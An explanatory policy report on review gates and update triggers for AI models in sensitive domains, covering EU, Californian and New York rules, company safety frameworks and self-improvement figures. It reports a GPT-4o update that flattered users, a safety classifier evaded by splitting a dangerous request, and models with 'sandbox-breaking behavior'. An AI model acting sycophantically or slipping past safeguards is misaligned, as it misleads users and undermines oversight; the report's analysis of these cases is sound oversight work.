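# External Review of AI Model Changes in Sensitive Domains, and Its Effect on Update Frequency

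## What a review gate on model changes is

A review gate on AI model changes is a rule that a developer may not move a changed model to its next stage until someone has finished a specified review of it. The next stage may be a training run, use inside the company or release to the public. A model change here means any change to the model or the software around it that can affect how the AI system behaves. In many gates, the company's own staff do the review. In an external review, the reviewers are people the developer neither employs nor controls. Their findings may be advisory, so the developer can go ahead regardless, or the change may need their approval, which is known as outside sign-off.

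Proposals usually apply the gate only to sensitive domains, because reviewing every change would delay even trivial fixes, such as correcting a spelling mistake. Sensitive domains are fields in which a model's errors or abilities could cause severe harm. Biology, cyber operations and medicine are familiar examples. AI research also belongs among them, because a model that is good at it can speed up the development of its successors.

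### How developers make and change a model

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers or more that together determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random and produce gibberish, and training adjusts them.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the longest and most expensive part. The developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after every batch adjusts the weights so that those predictions would have been slightly better. The resulting model has learned a great deal but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

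Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times without example answers to copy, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. For programming, the score may be whether the code passes its tests. Developers call these later steps post-training. They can repeat them many times on the same pretrained model, which is one reason models change so often.

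A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training, and a single run produces many. Outside reviewers test one particular checkpoint, and another saved two weeks later in the same run may behave differently.

### The layers of a deployed system

A user interacts with more than a model's weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that developers make after release into three layers. At the model layer, developers change the weights through more post-training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run).

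The system layer is the software around the model. It includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's words; safety classifiers, usually smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content; retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read; tools, such as a web browser or code execution; and routing, which sends each request to one of several models. The surface layer is the product as the customer sees it. The same model may behave differently in a chat application than through the programming interface businesses use, and a provider may swap one model for another mid-conversation.

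Small changes to the system layer can matter a lot in a sensitive domain. If a developer loosens a biology classifier, users can get answers that the model could already give. If the developer connects the model to a tool that runs code on a live network, it may be able to carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. Neither change alters the model's weights, yet Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer.

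They also looked at whether outsiders can tell when any of this happens. All nine companies they checked, each of which sells access to its own models, offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has been in continuous use since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Outsiders could not match an answer from any of the nine live services to the safety evaluation of the exact version that produced it. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access, so the companies may well keep better records in private. The public gap is still a problem for a review gate, because outside sign-off covers one version and nobody outside can confirm that the company is running it.

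### How much of the work AI already does

Self-improvement is the use of AI systems to improve themselves or their successors. In its most limited form, AI writes the code that trains models. More advanced forms include, in order, generating or grading training data (for instance, scoring another model's answers during reinforcement learning), running experiments, and choosing which experiments are worth running. In the most advanced form, full recursive self-improvement, models build their successors, generation after generation, without human involvement.

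*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. On a fixed exercise in making training code run faster, Claude's speed-up rose from roughly threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

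Claude can also run experiments, within limits. In one demonstration, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) work on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

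The evidence on choosing directions is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done next. The best April 2026 model made the better suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its November 2025 predecessor. These figures are stronger evidence of improvement between models than of parity with researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

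In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to cover the full range of the company's research and development work. It uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no work at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time.

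*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) records two targets set by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT: an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI declared the first target met in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. By "intern" it meant a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks lasting a few days. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" on the second.

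All of these are the companies' own figures. The only substantial outside check covers Anthropic alone. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the acceleration still came from human researchers using AI as an assistant. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development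 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, and said that publishing the details would help others go faster.

Today's systems are somewhere past the middle of the range. They do most of the coding and much of the experimenting, while people choose the direction and judge the results.

### Three places where a gate can stand

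Suppose a developer sells version 4 of a model to pharmaceutical companies and wants version 5 to be better at troubleshooting laboratory work. Biology is a sensitive domain, so outside reviewers must sign off on the changes.

The first gate comes before the training run, and it is the only one that can prevent a dangerous model from being created. In January the developer sends the reviewers its plan, which covers the extra data on laboratory methods, the reinforcement-learning tasks, and the protection of the weights against theft. Because version 5 doesn't exist yet, the reviewers have to base their decision on tests of version 4 and an estimate of how much the new training will increase its abilities. They ask the developer to drop a collection of papers on making viruses more transmissible, and it does. This takes almost no work before training, but afterward it might mean starting again.

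By April training has finished and the developer has picked a checkpoint. The second gate comes before internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper define as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that built it. This stage carries risks even though the users are employees, because companies often give their staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code and launch training runs. The reviewers therefore test version 5 without its refusals. They find it a little better than expected at biology and much better at writing training code. They approve it for the developer's biologists but not for the teams building version 6. If the only gate were at public release, version 5 could have been helping to build version 6 for weeks before any outsider saw it.

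In practice, it is hard to decide when this gate should apply. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems have no release dates and that companies can adjust them continuously, so someone has to define which adjustments count as a new version.

The third gate comes before public release. In May the reviewers can now test the whole system, including its system prompt, classifiers and tools. They find that the biology classifier misses a dangerous request when a user splits it into several innocent-looking questions. The developer retrains the classifier, the reviewers repeat that part of the test, and version 5 goes on sale in June. Of the three gates, this one lets reviewers test the most realistic version of the system and protects the most people. It cannot prevent theft of the weights or misuse inside the company in the preceding months.

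Anthropic has recently held models back at all three points. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. It has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of others, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The company set each hold itself, without outside sign-off. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see the new one. The blogger concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and so believes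 there was a real delay. An outside reviewer with access to the training schedule could confirm whether there was.

### A review that takes longer than the model lasts

Version 5 went through review easily because the developer didn't change it while the reviewers worked. Developers seldom have a reason to do that. Suppose the April review takes four weeks and the developer continues reinforcement learning in the meantime. When the approval arrives, it covers a checkpoint the developer no longer wants, and a better one is ready that no outsider has tested. The developer can release the older version, submit the newer one and wait again, or argue that the two are so similar that the first approval should cover both. Stopping training in April would have avoided this choice, but the developer would have lost four weeks of progress.

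In July the developer gives version 5 a tool for ordering chemicals from a supplier. The weights are still the ones the reviewers approved, but the system can now do something they never tested. Whether it must go back to them depends on the trigger, which is the stated condition under which a change needs review. Laws and company frameworks set different triggers.

Something close to the April problem has already happened, though the review was advisory and delayed nothing. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave an outside assessment of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold, a level of ability set in advance as a sign of danger. In the sixteen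 weeks between those dates, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more models, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

AI assistance makes the mismatch worse. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in its development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Outside reviewers know the systems less well, so they are unlikely to be faster. If METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic's models are improving at twice their former pace, the company now makes about as much progress during an eleven-week review as it used to make in twenty-two weeks.

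## Which changes trigger review under current laws and company frameworks

The developer added the chemical-ordering tool to version 5 in July. Under European rules, it would have to ask whether the change was big enough to need a fresh assessment. Under California's rules, it would apply a test it had written itself. It would not need an outsider's permission to go ahead under either set of rules.

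Under most of the triggers in current laws and company frameworks, the developer judges whether a change requires review, and that review is usually internal or advisory.

### When a changed model counts as a new one in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

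If new models trigger review, someone has to decide when a changed model counts as new. The answer in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) depends on who makes the change. If the original provider makes it, the model remains the same model from the start of its main pretraining run until retirement, however much the provider fine-tunes or distils it. Version 5 would therefore count as the same model as version 4 if the developer had built both from the same pretrained base. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) gives the same interpretation.

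Under the Commission's test, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a hospital group that fine-tunes the model with 10²² FLOP uses one two-thousandth of that. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Anyone who exceeds the cutoff when modifying a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to providers of such models.

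Few modifiers will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as high and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

The Commission reasons that a modification using this much computing will probably change the model significantly. The threshold is relative because the same amount of extra training data takes more computing on a larger model. This is a sensible way to decide who should do the paperwork, but a poor guide to danger, because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of its training computing, far below the threshold. The guidelines allow some flexibility, since they treat the one-third figure only as an indication of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Adding a chemical-ordering tool, however, requires no training, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that the test mainly concerns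 fine-tuning and does not address many changes to the software around the model.

### What the EU Code requires when a provider changes its own model

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's later changes to a model never produce a new model, so the Act brings those changes under review by making risk assessment a continuous duty. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns that duty into detailed commitments, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

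The central document is the Model Report, in which the company explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company must give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" this explanation.

The Code's examples of such grounds include changes in a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (what its surroundings let it do). Further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer could each cause such changes. The examples also include a serious incident, even one involving a similar model, and a better testing method that shows the old results to be wrong.

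For version 5, much depends on the argument in the original report. If the developer argued that the model was safe because users would still have to obtain any dangerous materials themselves, adding an ordering tool invalidates part of that argument. If the developer instead assumed from the start that customers would connect the model to suppliers, it could reasonably conclude that nothing material had changed.

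Once a company decides that a deliberate change is material, the Code requires it to finish a full risk assessment and update the report before making the change available on the market. The company can reuse any earlier tests that still apply. For updates with other causes, such as an incident, it only has to finish within a reasonable time.

Two requirements apply even if a company never notices a material change. It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a more capable one within a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Between full assessments, it must also run lighter tests, which it can automate, at trigger points that it sets out and justifies in its safety framework. These might come after a set length of time, after a set amount of training, or when more users get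 access.

The full assessment must normally include independent external evaluators. Samwald and colleagues define these as evaluators who don't depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and who reach their conclusions free from its control. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, including external ones. The Code exempts companies from external evaluation in two cases. A company that searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one, but it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company may also skip external evaluation for a model that is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed.

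That second exemption could apply to a great many updates. Say the developer makes version 5.1, a cheaper variant. It can compare the variant with version 5, provided that version 5 has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. For each risk, it must then satisfy three conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
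- no known difference in design, tools or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The company may disregard minor capability gains if they don't materially raise the risk. These conditions are sensible for a model that really is a weaker copy, but the company itself applies them, using quick tests to decide whether outsiders need to run slower ones.

External evaluators also have no veto. The Code requires external review for many changes, but it never requires outside sign-off. The evaluators' findings go into the Model Report, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company sends the AI Office an updated report within five business days of confirming it. The report can come up to 15 business days later if the Office already has an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. The changed model may already be on sale by then.

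### Internal use and high-risk products in the EU

The EU's triggers are less clear for a model that may never go on sale, such as one that helps build its successor. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Kwon and Casper argue that the AI Act covers more internal use than this, because a company that uses a model internally usually builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But they note that detailed Model Reports are due only when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get the company's general safety framework.

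One clause requires the company to outline in each Model Report the methods it plans to use on the model over the next six months, including any part that other AI models will play. The AI Office could therefore learn in advance that version 5 will help build version 6, but only at a high level and only if version 5 is on sale.

The Act has a separate trigger for AI systems in high-risk uses, which include many medical devices. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a company must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining that the original assessment did foresee does not require a new one. After such retraining, a hospital's scan-reading system might call a shadow harmless that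 it would have flagged the day before, and the radiologist would not know why.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which permitted changes each group of users should hear about. They do not think users should be told about every update, since a clinician in acute care has no time to read the notices.

### California and New York leave the definition to developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, have nearly identical triggers. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. For later changes, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Neither law defines "substantially modified".

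If the developer of version 5 defined a modification as substantial only when it involved a new pretraining run, neither the chemical-ordering tool nor a year of reinforcement learning on laboratory tasks would count. A more cautious competitor could write a definition that covered both. The two companies could then make the same change but have different obligations to the public.

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the maximum fine as $1 million per violation and add that it remains legally unclear what would count as one. The penalty gives companies an incentive to define their review triggers vaguely, because a more precise trigger makes it easier to prove that a company ignored it.

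Both laws also partly cover internal use. A large developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and must send the state a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter. Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines "extensively". The state does not receive the test data behind the summaries and cannot independently check them. New York also requires large developers to register, but registration does not reveal which systems they are running.

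Neither state requires external review. SB 53 makes developers disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments, but a developer may truthfully report that none were involved.

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is one of two proposals that would give outsiders more power. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a government evaluation programme and forbid them to deploy a system without complying. The Department of Energy could request code, training data and model weights. However, Kwon and Casper find a large gap in the bill. It defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that stays inside the company, even one that is designing its successor.

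California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have let the state license outside private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to apply, and those certified would have gained a defence against some lawsuits.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

The state laws refer back to the developers' frameworks, so much of the detail has to come from those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

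The findings on wording are the most relevant to what triggers a review. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. An outsider would often struggle to predict from these frameworks whether a particular change would lead to a review, or to show afterward that it should have.

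Some companies have set more exact triggers. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment for a model that was "notably more capable". A model met that test if it had a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

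OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on judgement. It applied to every frontier model the company planned to release, and to incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It also covered deployment changes, such as major new features, if they meant that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. This wording would probably cover the chemical-ordering tool, which a trigger based on training would miss. But a company has to test an update before it can discover that the increase in capability was unexpected.

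Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised those early frameworks. Anthropic now issues Risk Reports, such as the July 2026 one that METR assessed. These reports have the advantage of covering accumulated progress whether or not any single update was large, but each covers only the models that existed on its cut-off date.

In all three older frameworks, the company itself decided whether a change met the trigger. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal safety group made a recommendation and leadership decided.

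### A proposal for triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing phrases like "material change" with three kinds of measurable trigger, each with its own consequence.

A capability trigger applies when an update changes a model's score on a set of benchmarks by more than a stated amount, significantly changes how often the model refuses requests in a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The developer must then fully re-evaluate the model under the AI Act.

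A drift trigger is meant to catch changes in behaviour that aren't obviously gains or losses in ability. The tester sends the same large set of prompts to the system at intervals and compares the answers statistically. One method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the whole set of embeddings has moved. A simpler method counts how often the model still follows a required format. If the shift exceeds a calibrated threshold, the developer must update its documentation.

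A component trigger applies whenever the developer changes part of the software around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, a tool or the routing between models. No measurement is necessary. The developer logs the change and discloses it within a fixed period.

Under this scheme, the component trigger would apply as soon as the developer added the chemical-ordering tool. If safety tests then showed that version 5 could now complete a dangerous purchase, the capability trigger would apply too.

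Drift triggers are attractive mainly because outsiders could run the tests themselves through ordinary customer access. All the other triggers described so far depend on the developer noticing a change and admitting that it matters. However, customers who run such tests might currently break their contracts. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found that six have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking outright or restrict competing uses in language broad enough to discourage it. They therefore propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

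They leave the thresholds open and give numbers only as illustrations. They also expect companies to tune their models to any known tests, and suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some private. A component log could have the opposite weakness of recording far too much. A company that edits its system prompt every day would generate hundreds of entries a year, and regulators could face the overload that Ferrario and Hatherley worry about for clinicians. That seems tolerable if the log is for searching after a problem appears, but much less so if somebody has to read each entry before the change can go ahead.

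None of the three triggers would by itself require external review or sign-off. They determine when a developer must test or disclose something, and a law would also have to specify who does the testing.

### Would any of them have caught the GPT-4o update?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

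The following week, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and this had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

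The case is a useful test because the change affected a huge number of people but did not involve weapons or hacking. Most of the triggers would not have applied to it.

The one-third test would not have applied, since OpenAI was changing its own model. SB 53, which was not yet law, covers catastrophic risks. Under it, OpenAI would have applied its own definition of a substantial modification, and it considered this update minor. OpenAI's framework at the time tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and the update brought no unexpected leap in any of these.

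A trigger based on elapsed time, like Anthropic's six months of accumulated fine-tuning, would probably have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the model was almost a year old and OpenAI had updated it several times. But reviewers would have tested for dangerous capabilities, so they could have followed the policy fully and still approved a sycophantic model.

The EU Code, published that July, comes closer. Its list of material changes includes changes in propensities, and sycophancy is a propensity. It also names risks to public mental health among those that companies should consider. A company that recognised before release that an update would make its model flatter vulnerable people would have had a strong reason to do a full assessment. OpenAI had not recognised this, because its measurements gave little indication of it. The Code's trigger would have been much more effective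 after complaints began, but by then OpenAI was already withdrawing the update.

The drift trigger in Abraham and Bucknall would have had the best chance of catching the sycophancy. If the fixed prompts had included some from people describing risky plans or personal troubles, the answers would probably have shifted measurably, even if nobody had thought to test for sycophancy. But their proposal requires only a documentation update in that case, which would not have stopped the release. The capability trigger would have helped only if the safety tests had happened to cover flattery.

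The component trigger would have required OpenAI to log its first emergency fix but not the update that caused the fault. The update changed the model's weights through post-training, and weights are not on the list of components. The fix, made two days later, changed the system prompt, which is on the list.

A drift test would have worked better if a large shift in behaviour had required OpenAI to hold the update until someone had read a sample of the changed answers. The flattery would have been hard to miss in that sample. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something was wrong, but they had no power to stop the release, and the numbers in favour of it looked reassuring.

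### How small changes add up

All of these triggers need a threshold and a baseline to measure changes from. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, many small changes can add up to a very large one without triggering a review.

Suppose outside reviewers approve a model that scores 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and any gain of 10 points or more requires a new review. The developer then releases monthly updates that each add 4 points.

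| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version | 40% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 44% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Update 2 | 48% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Update 3 | 52% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Update 4 | 56% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Update 5 | 60% | 4 points | 20 points |
| Update 6 | 64% | 4 points | 24 points |

No update comes close to the threshold when compared with the previous version, even though the model has improved by 24 points in half a year. The third update does trigger a review if the comparison is with the version that the reviewers approved. That update should become the new baseline, but only after the reviewers have finished with it. If the baseline moved with each release, the rule would again compare each update only with the one before it.

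Small changes can add up to a large one without prompt disclosure, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February, while also adding tools and changing how staff use it. If fine-tuning adds half a point each working day, the system gains 20 points in eight weeks, though each day's change looks trivial to the people making it. Under the state laws, the next quarterly summary might mention the result, but no disclosure would be due before then if the company's definition applied to each change separately.

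The EU Code handles a series of small changes better than the state laws do. A company must ask whether it has undermined the explanation in its existing Model Report, which tends to make the last assessment the point of comparison. Kwon and Casper warn, however, that a company could still judge each step immaterial in isolation. The exemption for similarly safe models also has something close to a fixed baseline, because a model can serve as the comparison for later ones only if it has completed the full assessment itself. Read strictly, this prevents a company from exempting version 5.1 because it resembles version 5, then version 5.2 because it resembles version 5.1.

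A fixed baseline for the model's score is still not enough if changes in different layers combine. For example, a dangerous request might succeed only when the biology classifier misses it and the model can then give a usable answer. At the time of review, the classifier misses 4% of these requests and the model can answer half of those, so 2% succeed overall. The developer later adjusts the classifier to block fewer legitimate customers, which raises its miss rate to 8%, and further training raises the share the model can answer to 54%. Each figure has risen by only 4 points, but 4.3% of dangerous requests now succeed. Only a test of the whole system against the reviewed version would show that the risk had more than doubled.

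Fixed baselines also have practical problems. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, two equally good models would typically differ by about 7 points by chance, so a 10-point trigger would sometimes be set off by chance alone. With 1,000 questions, the typical difference falls to about 2 points. Another problem is that a model that already scores 95% can't gain another 10 points, however much more dangerous it becomes. The reviewers then need a harder test, and they have to run it on both the old and new versions to keep the comparison fair.

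That means keeping the old version available, even after the company retires it from public use, and being able to confirm that it is the right one. Both are technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, keeps old versions available and identifies each by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can verify that two copies are identical. A developer that didn't want its old models in public use could store the last reviewed version and let reviewers run the same tests on it and the new version.

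## How sensitive domains are defined, and how training elsewhere affects them

Keeping the last reviewed version of a model lets reviewers measure how much it has changed, but they also have to know which changes are dangerous. Improvement in biology as a whole is too broad to trigger a review, because it includes harmless changes such as explaining photosynthesis better. Developers therefore narrow each domain to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their frameworks prescribe stronger safeguards. They usually start from a particular harm, ask what currently stops people from causing it, and test whether the model removes that obstacle.

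### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds in this domain, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers new weapons, where the main obstacle is that few people can design them, a number Anthropic suggests is in the hundreds. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could design, produce and release such a weapon with the model in place of one of these specialists.

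The CB-1 tests are mostly automated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, describes three. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but admits that it can't be sure. The uncertainty matters little to the company because it already applies the matching safeguards.

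CB-2 depends much more on human judgement. Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1 and to rate that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. The two pairs that included a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others.

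That looks like evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise, at least for this task. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

The company reached the same conclusion in November about its successor, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results of two similar exercises, in which 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained how high a score would have changed it.

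The complaint applies to other companies too. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks they studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable criteria. The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, according to its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). An outside reviewer comparing this year's model with last year's would have to check that both were assessed against the same threshold.

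### Cyber operations

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines two levels of hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

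To judge whether a model reaches the High level, OpenAI has used hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model.

Anthropic reports cyber results separately from the thresholds in its policy, so the two companies' models have no common scale. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the company's latest figures, from a test of whether its models could find 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so a reviewer can't use these percentages to judge whether Mythos 5.2 would count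 as Critical at OpenAI. A review gate that covered both companies would need its own definition and tests.

### AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The first is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the rate of AI progress doubles and the automation of research is a plausible and substantial cause.

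Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which the computing used for training and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling each researcher's output, because progress also depends on computing power and doesn't rise in proportion to the work put in.

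Anthropic tests whether a model could replace its staff by putting it into a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asking it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%, and reports that Mythos 5.1 falls short. It measures pace by combining many benchmarks into one index. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with an uncertainty range of about 158 to 169, and Opus 5, from July, scored 160.7. The index can show a trend over several models, but it is weak evidence about any single update.

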